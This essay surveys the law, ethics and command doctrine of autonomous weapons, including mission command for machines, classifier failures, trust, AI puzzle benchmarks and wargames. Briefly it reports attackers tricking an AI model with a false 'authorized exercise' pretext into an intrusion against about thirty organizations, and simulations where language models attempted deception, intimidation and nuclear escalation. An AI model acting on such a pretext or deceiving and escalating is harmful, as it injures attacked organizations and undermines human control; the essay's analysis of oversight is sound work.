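Other lawyers think that autonomous systems will remain weapons however capable they become, and that every duty under IHL will stay with people. Charlie Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general whom Crootof cites, opposes a special legal regime for each new technology and would insist on strict adherence to the existing law of war. *The Combatant's Stance* (Ohlin 2016) quotes the Geneva law professor Marco Sassóli, who says that even weapons that can learn are "not addressees of the law".

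*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the principle of distinction requires combatants not to make civilians the object of attack, and that it binds the person who sends the drone. According to the article, critics misunderstand the principle when they make the common legal objection that using autonomous weapons seems to violate it because the weapons cannot reliably tell legitimate targets from protected people.

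One good reason to treat the drone as a weapon is that a rule can guide only someone who can understand it and choose to follow it. Another is that if the drone had duties of its own, a commander could blame it for breaking them. Even if the drone tells tanks from tractors better than any gunner, it is still a weapon, just as a guided bomb is still a weapon though it is more accurate than an unguided one. Directive 3000.09 also places legal duties only on people.

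ICRAC, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, reads the treaty differently in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*. The rule on distinction requires whoever directs operations to direct them only against military objectives. ICRAC argues that a machine directing operations would have to be able to make this distinction "at all times", although people can't always do so in smoke or under fire. Lawyers who regard the drone as a weapon would reply that the commander directs the operation and the drone carries it out. This reply is convincing for an hour's flight over a front line, but it would be much less so for a system that roamed a country for a month, because the commander would know almost nothing about the attacks he had supposedly decided on.

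In the doctoral thesis *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law*, Akkus (2020) concludes that systems without meaningful human control are not strictly weapons and calls them "robot combatants", but does not treat them as soldiers. The rules on distinction and proportionality presuppose human judgment, so machines will typically fail to satisfy them. Akkus also concludes that meaningful control requires a person to select each target and decide to attack it.

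Treating an autonomous weapon as a weapon complicates the comparison with delegating to soldiers, because a sergeant has legal duties of his own and a drone does not. A commander can still use the methods that work on soldiers, as Corn proposes, but he has to verify in advance what a gunner would have verified on the spot. His own legal burden is therefore heavier, even if the drone fires no more often than a platoon would.

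### When an enemy would have to treat a machine as a combatant

Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, considers the machine from the enemy's side. He uses "combatant" in its everyday sense and adapts a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing suggested calling a computer a thinking machine if a person exchanging written messages with it could not tell it from a human. In Ohlin's version, the machine passes if, seen from a distance, it does everything a human fighter does, such as attacking enemy targets, protecting its own side and trying to obey the law. Its opponents can then destroy it, avoid it, or surrender and hope that it spares them, as they could with a person.

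To choose well, soldiers facing an autonomous weapon must predict what it will do, and Ohlin argues that the only practical way is to attribute beliefs and aims to it. When a drone drops behind a ridge, a tank commander might think the drone has seen him and wants to approach unnoticed. Ohlin calls this attitude the "combatant's stance". He borrows the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can predict a chess computer's moves by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has any. The most demanding case would be a machine whose restraint we could explain only by supposing that it accepted the norms of professional soldiers.

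The drone that hunts tanks falls well short of this, because a tank crew could defeat it with camouflage or a wooden decoy without considering what it believes. Even for a far more capable machine, "have to" may be too strong. Ohlin assumes that opponents cannot examine the machine's inner workings, but an army that captured one and studied its software might predict its behavior from the code.

Treating a machine as a combatant does not settle its moral status. Ohlin imagines an army of children too young to be responsible for their acts. The International Criminal Court could not try them, but both sides would still have to fight under IHL. Similarly, enemies could treat a machine as a combatant in battle and destroy it after capture.

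Nor does the machine's status decide whether its commander is guilty. Ohlin draws on the Israeli trial of Adolf Eichmann, who used a bureaucracy to organize mass murder. The German jurist Claus Roxin, influenced by the case, developed a theory of how a leader commits crimes through an organization that carries out his orders as a matter of course. Its members may have a good deal of discretion and may be guilty themselves, and the leader is still a principal offender. Ohlin concludes that a commander who deliberately uses a machine to kill civilians is guilty, whether the machine is a tool or a responsible agent. He thinks that the law is much less ready for commanders who are only reckless, because international criminal law has no equivalent of manslaughter. (Superior responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes, is a separate doctrine.)

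### A right that soldiers give up only to people

The combatant's legal privilege to kill has a moral counterpart. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves, and Jenkins ask why being killed by a robot might wrong a soldier when being killed by a human enemy need not.

They argue that by enlisting, a soldier gives up part of his right not to be killed, so enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war do not wrong him if they kill him. He does so because people have a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, and foreign soldiers could not defend their country if they wronged every enemy they shot. Enemy soldiers give up the same part of their right in return.

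When one person gives up a right in this way, another gains a permission. The philosophers argue that only someone capable of bearing duties can hold such a permission, and that bearing duties requires the ability to recognize moral reasons and hold back because of them. They think that even a machine that followed every rule could not appreciate the value of human life, because it has no sense of its own mortality and no projects that matter to it.

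A soldier who deploys an autonomous weapon has permission to kill enemy soldiers, but he cannot pass that permission on to the machine. Similarly, a client who lets her accountant read her financial records doesn't thereby allow him to send them to another firm. So the soldier wrongs the enemy soldiers the machine kills, even if a human soldier could rightly have killed them all.

The philosophers do not claim that this objection outweighs the lives a machine might save. They also assume that soldiers on both sides are moral equals, which other philosophers dispute. One of the three admits that he does not share the feeling that death by robot is worse than death at the hands of a terrorist.

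The argument applies only if the machine itself does the targeting, so landmines and homing missiles are useful test cases. Skerker and colleagues say that when a soldier fires a gun, the soldier, not the gun, targets the enemy. They say much the same of a submarine's missile officer, who never sees the people he kills. A homing missile therefore raises no new problem if a pilot has chosen its target.

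The landmine is a harder case because the soldier who lays it chooses no particular victim, and it may kill someone years later. Skerker and colleagues don't discuss mines at length, but they accept that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is merely the means by which a person kills. Their argument concerns future machines that can follow the rules of war at least as well as people. By that standard, a mine is only a tool, as are the drone that hunts tanks and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon that searches for enemy radars. The argument probably applies to few weapons in use today, if any.

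Skerker and colleagues argue that a machine could follow the moral rules of war without being a moral agent to whom soldiers could give up their right. Soldiers break the rules when they get the facts wrong, such as by mistaking a camera for a gun, when they judge the morality of the situation badly, or when they react too slowly. A machine could outperform them by getting the facts right and reacting quickly, without understanding anything about morality.

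This reply leads to a strange result. Suppose an army fits its mines with sensors that stop them from exploding under civilians, and later adds software that recognizes soldiers who are surrendering. Each change spares people. But once the mine is capable enough to count as choosing its own targets, the army wrongs every enemy soldier the mine kills, in a way it did not with the crude version. Skerker and colleagues could answer that crude mines are wrong for a different reason, that they also kill civilians, but that wouldn't explain why the enemy soldier has a new complaint about the better mine.

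*The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the objections that rest on machines not being human, including the claim that a decision to kill requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Robert Sparrow makes a related objection in *Robots and respect*, but concedes that its strongest version depends on the robot itself doing the killing. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, he writes, then whether its use disrespects the enemy depends on an essentially conventional account of respect. States could then help to settle the matter by agreeing in a treaty that killing people this way is unacceptable.

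## Commander's intent and mission command as a way to direct machines

A commander who treats an autonomous weapon as a weapon must decide before launch much of what a gunner would decide on the spot. Armies have long had a similar problem with people, because a general cannot foresee everything a lieutenant will encounter. Their answer is mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. Several officers and researchers want to direct machines in the same way.

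### Mission command and detailed command

Mission command comes from the Prussian army. After Napoleon defeated it, its reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The main tool of this approach is the commander's intent, which states an operation's purpose, key tasks and end state. The intent should fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember.

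Under detailed command, the commander also prescribes the steps. Subordinates carry them out in order and ask for instructions if one fails. Armies mix the two styles. No commander relies entirely on either, according to a 1996 Marine Corps publication quoted in *The Trouble with Mission Command* (Hill and Niemi, 2017). The US Army tells commanders to consider how much they trust a unit, how well they and the unit understand each other, and how ambiguous the legal and ethical questions are. It also recommends tighter control when many units must coordinate closely, as in a river crossing. Even then, subordinates must use their initiative if their orders stop making sense.

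Practice lags behind the doctrine. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the US Army's training and doctrine command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Detailed command therefore probably accounts for some of the success that defenders of autonomous weapons cite when they point out that armies succeed without approving each shot.

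### The backbrief

A commander who leaves the method to a subordinate needs to know that the subordinate has understood the purpose. The commander can check this with a backbrief, in which the subordinate explains how he plans to carry out the mission. The plan shows what the subordinate thinks the order is for, which the commander could not learn from hearing him repeat it.

A US Army manual gives an example from the Civil War that works like a backbrief by letter. In April 1864, General Grant told General Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. The manual's excerpt from Grant's letter does not mention this aim. Sherman had inferred it from the plan for all the Union armies to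 act together, and Grant could see from the reply that Sherman understood the whole design.

### What the principles would require of a machine

The US Army bases mission command on seven principles.

| Principle | Among soldiers | For a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training and experience show what a unit can do | Test results for the terrain, weather and enemy it will meet |
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have grounds to rely on each other | Evidence that lets the commander predict its behavior |
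| Shared understanding | Common doctrine, language and view of the situation | Data that replace what officers learn together |
| Commander's intent | A short statement of purpose, key tasks and end state | A way to work out what serves the purpose after the situation changes |
| Mission orders | Orders state the result and leave the method open | The ability to plan, plus everything the order omits because soldiers already know it |
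| Disciplined initiative | A duty to depart from orders that no longer fit, within the intent | A way to detect that the order no longer fits, and to tell a sound departure from a malfunction |
| Risk acceptance | The commander weighs the likely gain against the danger | Thresholds that somebody sets in advance |

Competence and risk acceptance carry over fairly well, since armies already test weapons and set limits on their use. Trust carries over only in part. A lieutenant is more willing to act on her own if she believes her captain will back her afterwards. A machine needs no such encouragement, but the captain still has to trust it. Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls trust the "golden thread" of the doctrine and notes that software updates bring a third party into the relationship. A captain who has watched a lieutenant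 for a year can expect her to react much as she did before, but he would have to allow for changes in a machine's behaviour after every update.

Disciplined initiative is the hardest principle to transfer to machines. One of the US Army's examples is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943, when strong winds scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever nearby looked German or Italian, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. Some German reports overestimated their numbers tenfold. The Army celebrates this as initiative, but if wind blew a swarm of armed drones off course and they attacked everything nearby that looked German, it would treat that as a malfunction and ground the fleet.

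The difference is that the Army trusted the paratroopers to recognize a military target in a place they had never studied, and to know what their attacks were for. American rules therefore give machines less freedom to act than soldiers. If a soldier cannot decide whether to ask first or seize a fleeting opportunity, the US Army wants him to act, provided he stays within the commander's intent. Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits must break off or get further input.

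### The mined bridge

Suppose a lieutenant receives this order at ten in the evening:

> Seize the bridge at the mill so that the supply column can cross before dawn and reach the battalion cut off in the hills. Keep the enemy away from the crossing until the last truck is over. At the end, the column is on the far bank and the houses by the river are still standing.

At two in the morning, her engineers find that the bridge is mined. They need four hours to clear it, and the column's 60 trucks need another half hour to cross, so the last one would reach the far bank at 6:30, an hour and a half after dawn.

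There is a ford two kilometers upstream. Checking the riverbed and bringing up the trucks would take 45 minutes, and the ford can take one truck every two minutes, so the last truck would be across at 4:45. If the lieutenant waited half an hour for the captain's permission, the last truck would be across at 5:15. The captain didn't mention the ford in her order, but she gave her reason for taking the bridge, and crossing at the ford would serve the same purpose.

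Under US Army doctrine, she should report what she intends to do and go ahead unless the captain forbids it. She should also consider whether the change might disrupt other units' plans. If friendly artillery is due to shell the ford at three, for example, she must not send trucks there.

Now suppose the captain gives the task to a group of armed ground robots instead, and engineers translate the order into settings.

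| Setting | Value | Effect when the bridge is mined |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Within 400 meters of the bridge | The robots cannot go to the ford |
| Time | 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Protection ends at five, even if trucks are still waiting |
| Target types | Armored vehicles; people carrying rifles or rocket launchers | A man holding only a detonator matches neither type |
| Stop conditions | The captain's signal; five minutes without a link; civilians in the line of fire | No condition covers a bridge that trucks can't use |
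| Success | Robots at both ends and no enemy in the area for ten minutes | The system reports success |

The robots capture the bridge, hold it until five and report success, while the trucks wait on the wrong bank. The robots' settings all come from the order, but none represents the words "so that". The settings therefore don't link the bridge to the column or the column to the battalion.

The engineers could add the ford as a second area. That would solve the problem on this night, but on another night the ford might be flooded and there might be a ferry downstream. Nobody can list every contingency. Economists call this the problem of incomplete contracts.

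The engineers could instead give the system a goal, such as getting as many trucks as possible across by five. A system that could plan might then find the ford, but it might also send trucks over a half-cleared bridge, or fire on a family camped at the ford to clear it, if either choice got more trucks across. The lieutenant's order doesn't forbid these things because no captain would think it necessary. The engineers would have to add those rules and decide how many trucks each is worth.

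The settings do have an advantage. If refugees are sleeping beside the ford, the captain can be confident that robots confined to the bridge won't shoot them, as long as the confinement works. The lieutenant might misjudge the ford's depth and lose three trucks, or run into the refugees in the dark. A captain who worries more about such mistakes than about a late column might reasonably prefer the robots.

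### Four proposals for conveying intent

Four publications propose ways to get a commander's wishes into a machine. None of them reports a test on a working system.

Michael, a US Air Force major, used imagined future scenarios in his Army staff college thesis to apply all seven principles of mission command to autonomous weapons. He distinguishes weapons on a short tether, which work closely with a person, from weapons on a long tether, which operate for long periods with little oversight. On a short tether, the person can receive the order and interpret it for the machine. Michael prefers this arrangement where guidance is hard to program, because he considers a person's words or body language a better acknowledgment than a "blinking green light". A weapon on a long tether would need software containing the mission orders, the intent, the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict,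 along with the logic to judge whether an attack is legal. He doesn't explain how to write such software.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for periods when a machine is out of contact or acts too fast for people to intervene. She models it on the advance care directives that patients write to say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts by working through many scenarios in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow each decision.

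The document would describe the machine, its operating conditions and the missions the commander authorizes. It would record the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and would separate the functions the manufacturer is accountable for from the behavior the commander is accountable for. It would also cover legal obligations, safety, the recovery of damaged machines and the records needed for a later review. Devitt expects such orders to be more analytical than orders to people, with many more options and authorized decision paths. Her procedure includes something close to a backbrief, in which the planners must verify in simulation that the system has interpreted its orders correctly.

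Devitt acknowledges that much evidence suggests advance care directives, her medical precedent, do little to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. She answers that planners can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. This solves only part of the problem. The lieutenant's order failed because the bridge was mined, not because anyone had changed their mind. An advance control directive would have sent the robots to the ford only if someone had simulated the loss of the bridge.

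Elise Annett and James Giordano, both of the National Defense University, want to build the commander's intent into the algorithm. In May 2026, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, they argued that a person who approves only the final strike acts too late, because the software has already positioned the forces and ranked the targets, and that asking for approval at every step would be too slow. They propose translating the commander's authority into constraints and weights that shape all the system's decisions.

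Their model borrows from signal processing and treats the system's behavior as a mixture of slow and fast components. The slow ones represent lasting aims, such as the commander's intent, and the fast ones are reactions to local conditions. A weighting function preserves the slow components and strengthens or weakens the fast ones according to the mission and the acceptable risk.

The bridge example shows a weakness in this scheme. Leaving for the ford serves a lasting aim and abandoning the column to chase an enemy truck would defeat it, but both are equally sudden changes of behavior. A filter that sorts behavior by speed cannot distinguish them, so the weights would need other information about what the change is for. The model is also at an early stage. The text of the Breaking Defense article uses one of the model's three quantities to represent the system's actual behavior, but the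 caption to the article's graph uses the same quantity to represent supervisory constraints.

Eight months earlier, Annett and Giordano (2025) had used the same name for a more cautious scheme in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*. They wrote that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately, and that a human must immediately evaluate and approve decisions to designate and engage targets. The later article emphasizes design much more and approval much less, but it reports no improvement in machines' ability to interpret intent that would justify the change.

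In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, a researcher on the governance of autonomous systems, proposes checking a machine's authority while it operates. A mechanism outside the AI model, preferably anchored in separate hardware, would decide whether each action is permitted. Before a serious action, the system would pause for a fixed time and cancel the action if authorization did not arrive. The required authority would depend on the stakes, so a machine might move or gather sensor data by itself but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian sites.

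This would leave the robots more freedom than a fixed area around the bridge, because they could move to the ford without permission and ask before firing there. Something else would have to give them a reason to go, since Oktenli's mechanism can stop bad actions but does not propose good ones.

### Limits instead of intent

Critics can object that this way of directing machines is not really mission command. An area, a time window and a list of targets tell a machine what it may do, and a soldier who received only those would be under detailed command. Some officers' proposals support the objection. Air University's *Mission Command*, a collection of summaries of officers' papers, describes a 2020 paper in which Eric Steele suggests giving drone swarms mission-type orders in the form of "pre-programmed mission profiles". Such a profile supplies the method, which a mission order is supposed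 to leave to the recipient.

Hill and Niemi, who taught and studied at the US Army War College, predicted in 2017 that automation would strengthen central control. Coordinated robots would decide so quickly that a junior leader could not intervene without disrupting them, so important decisions would move up to higher headquarters. They compare this with early musketry, which rewarded massed fire and left junior leaders little room to improvise. They argue that central control has often worked very well. Their examples include the Macedonian phalanx, a dense block of spearmen that could not have functioned if the men inside it had made independent decisions.

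If that is right, the delegation argument survives in a weaker form. A commander who uses detailed command doesn't approve each shot either, so the argument's defenders can still say that controlling lethal force in advance is normal. But they can no longer compare the machine to a trusted lieutenant who sees that the plan has failed and finds another way to achieve its purpose. Even detailed command relies on some initiative, since the US Army expects soldiers to depart from a tightly controlled plan when it stops making sense. A machine that has only its settings can't do this, so its commander has to compensate with foresight, close supervision or a simpler mission.

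### Language models and the machine backbrief

The best reply to this objection is that machines no longer have to take their orders as settings. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) expect that a soldier could give an autonomous swarm an objective, its purpose and its limits, if the soldier and the algorithm shared enough reference points. They propose that the Army supply these by collecting data from its exercises and wargames. The machine could reply with an estimate of whether the available means fit the goal and how likely the mission was to succeed. This would be a kind of backbrief, although they present it as a forecast.

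Current language models can rephrase an order and generate questions about it. Given the order for the bridge, a model might well generate the question of whether the column may use another crossing if the bridge is unusable. A good lieutenant would ask the same question, which no list of settings would prompt.

It is harder to say how far a commander can rely on such a model. Annett and Giordano's doubts from September 2025 are weak evidence about current models, because the works they cite for the claim date from 2020. A case from November 2025, which Oktenli describes for the Modern War Institute, is stronger evidence. State-linked attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion against roughly thirty organizations. The model could work toward a purpose, but the attackers had given it a false one. People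 fall for forged orders too, though a lieutenant may know her captain's voice and can ask the sergeant whether the order sounds right. Oktenli concludes that the final check on authority should be placed where argument cannot change its result.

A backbrief is also useful only if it predicts what the subordinate then does. The lieutenant who explains the plan also leads the platoon. In a weapon, one program might write the explanation while another steers and aims, so a correct explanation would prove little about how the weapon will act. Testers could check how well restatements predict actions by giving a system orders that each contain a purpose and a hidden obstacle, scoring its restatements, and then running the missions in simulation. Suppose it restated 190 of 200 orders correctly but acted in line with the purpose in only 171 of those cases. Commanders could catch the ten misunderstandings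 from the backbrief before launch, but not the other 19 failures.

Commanders could use language models more modestly by keeping them at headquarters. At ten in the evening, a model could turn the captain's intent into draft settings and list the questions that the order leaves open. One question might concern the ford, which the captain could then add as a second area before the robots left. The robots would still operate under detailed command, but with better instructions. They would have no guidance on obstacles that neither the captain nor the model had thought of in time.

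## Judgment in situations nobody planned for

The lieutenant at the mined bridge would use the ford because she knows what the bridge was for. Judgment here means seeing that a rule does not fit the case and acting on the rule's purpose instead. If soldiers have it and machines lack it, premise 4 of the delegation argument is false.

### Judgment, accuracy and complicated rules

Suppose the soldier at the checkpoint has orders to fire on any car that passes the 50-meter line after ignoring three signals. He signals three times and the car keeps coming. Then he notices that his signal light has slipped on its mount and is shining into a ditch. The rule is meant to separate drivers who refuse to stop from drivers who would stop if they knew they had to, and it can't do that when the driver may not have seen the signals. So he shouts and waves a flashlight instead of firing.

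An automated gun might measure everything in the rule (one car, three signals, 50 meters) without error, but it would still shoot a driver who had seen no light. Classification accuracy is the share of cases that a system puts in the right category, using categories that someone else chose.

The engineers could add a rule that makes the gun hold fire if the light fails a self-test. The gun would then do what the soldier did, but the engineers would have exercised the judgment months earlier, when they thought of broken lights. Their rule would not help a driver dazzled by another truck's headlights, while a soldier can handle both cases without a rule for either.

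Judgment in this sense can go wrong. A nervous soldier may talk himself into an exception that gets people killed, which is one reason armies drill their troops. This kind of judgment also differs from conscience, which may lead a soldier to reject an order's purpose as well as its wording.

By this definition, a machine would have the judgment a commander needs if it reliably recognized when a rule didn't fit the situation and still served the rule's purpose, however it worked internally. Whether any machine can do this is therefore largely an empirical question.

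### Why a learned classifier can fail without warning

Many newer weapons recognize targets with a learned classifier. Instead of writing its rules one by one, engineers give a program thousands of labeled examples, and training software adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The software has no information about which features matter, so if every film of a threatening car comes from the dry season, the program may treat dust as a sign of threat.

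*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper introducing a test of AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, describes how a model that has memorized peculiarities of its training data performs well in development and poorly after release, often to its developers' surprise. Tests may not reveal the weakness because test data usually resemble the training data.

A simple classifier shows why there may be no warning. Suppose it judges cars only by speed, and engineers trained it on cars traveling at 20 to 70 kilometers an hour. Training produces the score *s* = (speed − 40) / 10, which the program converts into a probability of threat with the standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

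| Speed (km/h) | Score | Stated probability of threat | Training examples at this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 50% | Many |
| 60 | 2 | 88% | Many |
| 80 | 4 | 98% | None |
| 120 | 8 | 99.97% | None |

The program gives the most confident answer in the table for an ambulance racing to a hospital at 120 kilometers an hour, although it was not trained on such speeds, because its formula extends the trend. Many image classifiers, though far more complicated, have a similar defect. They divide their confidence among the categories they were trained on, so an object that belongs to none of those categories may still get a confident label.

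Engineers can add a second program that compares each input with the training data and makes the gun hold fire if the input looks unfamiliar. This program would flag the ambulance, because the gun measures speed, but not the slipped light, because the car, its speed and its distance would all be ordinary and the gun has no sensor for where the beam falls. An attacker who learned of the safeguard could also keep the gun from firing by driving an odd-looking car.

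### The firefight in Khowst

Soldiers can also be confidently wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. By his account, the platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. The men had climbed from seven thousand to ten thousand feet and taken casualties, and smoke from a burning ammunition cache was drifting up the ridge.

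Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom was nearly blinded by a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

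Ramos nevertheless concludes that people should continue to decide when to use lethal force in close ground combat. He accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wants it to inform the person making the decision rather than replace them.

The episode is weak evidence for either side of the debate over autonomous weapons, because the failure was in the information Ramos received. An advocate of these weapons could cite it against relying on human judgment, since Ramos had elite troops, air support and long experience, and his judgment still did not save the two men. But a machine that received the same three reports would probably have fired too, because they all pointed to the same conclusion.

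The agreement between the reports may also have been weaker evidence than it seemed. If three observers each independently make a given mistake one time in ten, all three will make it one time in a thousand. But men who have just heard that the enemy is closing in may take any movement for the enemy. If the second and third observers follow the first, the chance of a shared mistake is still one in ten. A leader with good judgment might have asked how the snipers knew, though that question is harder to think of after twenty hours of fighting.

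The obvious remedy for a mistake like this is a device that tracks every Ranger's position and blocks fire in that direction, much like the smart locks that Smith describes. It requires no judgment from the machine, and it would work for both a human platoon and an autonomous gun as long as the position reports were right. So the case supports having people and machines check each other, which is close to what Ramos recommends, but it doesn't show that human judgment is better. To show that, he would need cases in which all the reports agreed and a leader rightly held fire anyway.

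Ramos's other examples are more relevant. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a person at an upstairs window may be hanging laundry or aiming a rifle. Soldiers use context and social cues to interpret such scenes. Ramos thinks machines cannot do this, because "AI computes; it does not judge", and that more data will not change this.

That last step is weak, because a description of how a system works inside doesn't establish what it can't do. People once gave similar reasons why computers would never play good chess. The examples do show that the task is hard and that a list of target types won't accomplish it. They don't show how often soldiers judge such scenes correctly, and soldiers' record is far from perfect.

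### Anthropic's comparison with trained troops

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a similar comparison during a contract dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon responded by threatening to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards.

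Amodei excluded autonomous weapons because, he wrote, today's frontier AI systems (the most capable general models) are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also wrote that without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day", and that the guardrails they need do not exist yet.

Amodei's objection is narrower than Ramos's. He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He also offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but said it had not accepted. His objection could therefore no longer apply once the systems and the oversight improve. It also comes from one party to a dispute, although a company has little commercial reason to understate what its product can do.

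Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic was probably right about large language models, but that the Pentagon was not putting them in autonomous weapons or proposing to. The weapons he had in mind, like the drone that hunts tanks, use narrow image matching, so the person who launches them has to make the judgments in advance.

### Trust in a soldier and trust in a machine

A commander who sends a soldier into an unfamiliar situation also acts in advance, since she won't be there when he meets it. The political scientist Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks ask what justifies her trust in him, and whether she could trust a machine for the same reasons. Their slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish thin trust from thick trust. Thin trust rests on knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, which is all soldiers need from a rifle. Soldiers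 need thick trust in one another because training cannot cover everything that happens in battle. This kind of trust rests on knowing why someone acts, and it extends to situations that neither party has met before.

Roff and Danks focus on machines that respond to changes in context and plan beyond their immediate goal, which they expected in the near future. Such a machine may do something new even in familiar conditions, so its past behavior is a poor basis for thin trust. Thick trust fails as well, because the machine has no human beliefs or desires that would help soldiers work out its reasons. Paradoxically, more autonomy therefore produces less trust.

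In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) conclude that soldiers could not develop the deep trust they would need in these systems because of how armies bought, trained with and deployed them. They survey three possible changes. A specialist handler could learn to read one machine. A whole unit could train with it at boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armies could also reform development and purchasing so that everyone involved understood the machine and its uses. Roff and Danks suggest that all three changes may be necessary.

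Commanders can object that they rarely know a soldier's reasons either. They can make a good guess, based on shared training, a shared language and a lifetime among other people. If tests in thousands of strange situations showed that a machine behaved sensibly, commanders might not need to know its reasons. That would extend Corn's "compliance confidence" to surprises. But testers can only stage surprises they have thought of, whereas a captain's guess about his soldier extends to the slipped light, because the captain would have noticed it too.

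Soldiers' willingness to trust machines is poor evidence of how well the machines would judge situations nobody planned for. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports a survey in which US service members trusted AI-equipped systems more if the systems were nonlethal, had human supervision and rarely misidentified targets. These preferences are sensible, but people's trust in a machine may not match its reliability.

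### What the puzzle scores show about novelty

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests the claim that machines cannot cope with the unfamiliar. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and gets no instructions or stated goal. It has to press a few keys or select cells to work out what the objects do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers made each game unlike existing games and unlike the others in the set. The score compares the number of moves a player needs with the number that people need.

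Human testers could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but in March 2026 the best AI system scored about 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent on the standard harness, the common software through which every company's model plays. The model scored 99.9 percent on a second harness that lets it keep its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, but the lower score is the one to compare with other models' scores.

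On the second harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even in games that machines could finish. Astra wrote itself compact notes on how each game worked and planned from them. This is strong evidence that AI systems can do more than repeat what is in their training data.

The games are still easier for a machine than a checkpoint would be. They are turn-based, so nothing moves while the model reasons, whereas the soldier has nine seconds. The mechanics are fixed, and a player can usually recover from a wrong move by making another. A player can also learn what an object does by trying it, but a machine at a checkpoint can't test whether a driver is harmless by shooting at him. ARC Prize cautions that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

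Hardware is another limit. The standard run cost about $26,000 in computing, and a small attack drone cannot carry data-center hardware. It could send its pictures to a data center, but if jamming cuts the link, it has to rely on whatever its own processor can run. Small models are improving, so this limit may not last, but for now Astra's score is little evidence of how the drone would perform.

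An enemy also deliberately searches for situations nobody planned for. Suppose a drone's classifier misses 2 percent of tanks in tests, and the enemy tries 100 kinds of netting, paint and scrap metal on a captured drone. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of defeating the classifier, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Once one works, the enemy can put it on every tank, and the 2 percent miss rate from the tests no longer applies. People fall for decoys too, but a gunner who has seen the same odd scrap on the turrets of three tanks may become suspicious of a fourth.

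### Language models and experts in wargames

Language models are more likely to influence a war from headquarters than from inside a drone. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts as advisers to the president in the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. Over two rounds, the players chose responses and a preferred end state. The researchers designed the crisis to have no best move, so the experiment compares their tendencies without measuring whose judgment is better. Models and experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions, and the results varied with the model and with how the researchers had it play.

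A more alarming result comes from a simulation without human players, which Kenneth Payne of King's College London published in February 2026. Leading models played the heads of two nuclear powers against each other. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models attempted deception and intimidation and produced some 760,000 words of strategic reasoning. One side or the other used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, according to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which also points out that such games provide data about language models and not about people. Because no humans played the same game, nobody can tell how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the scenario.

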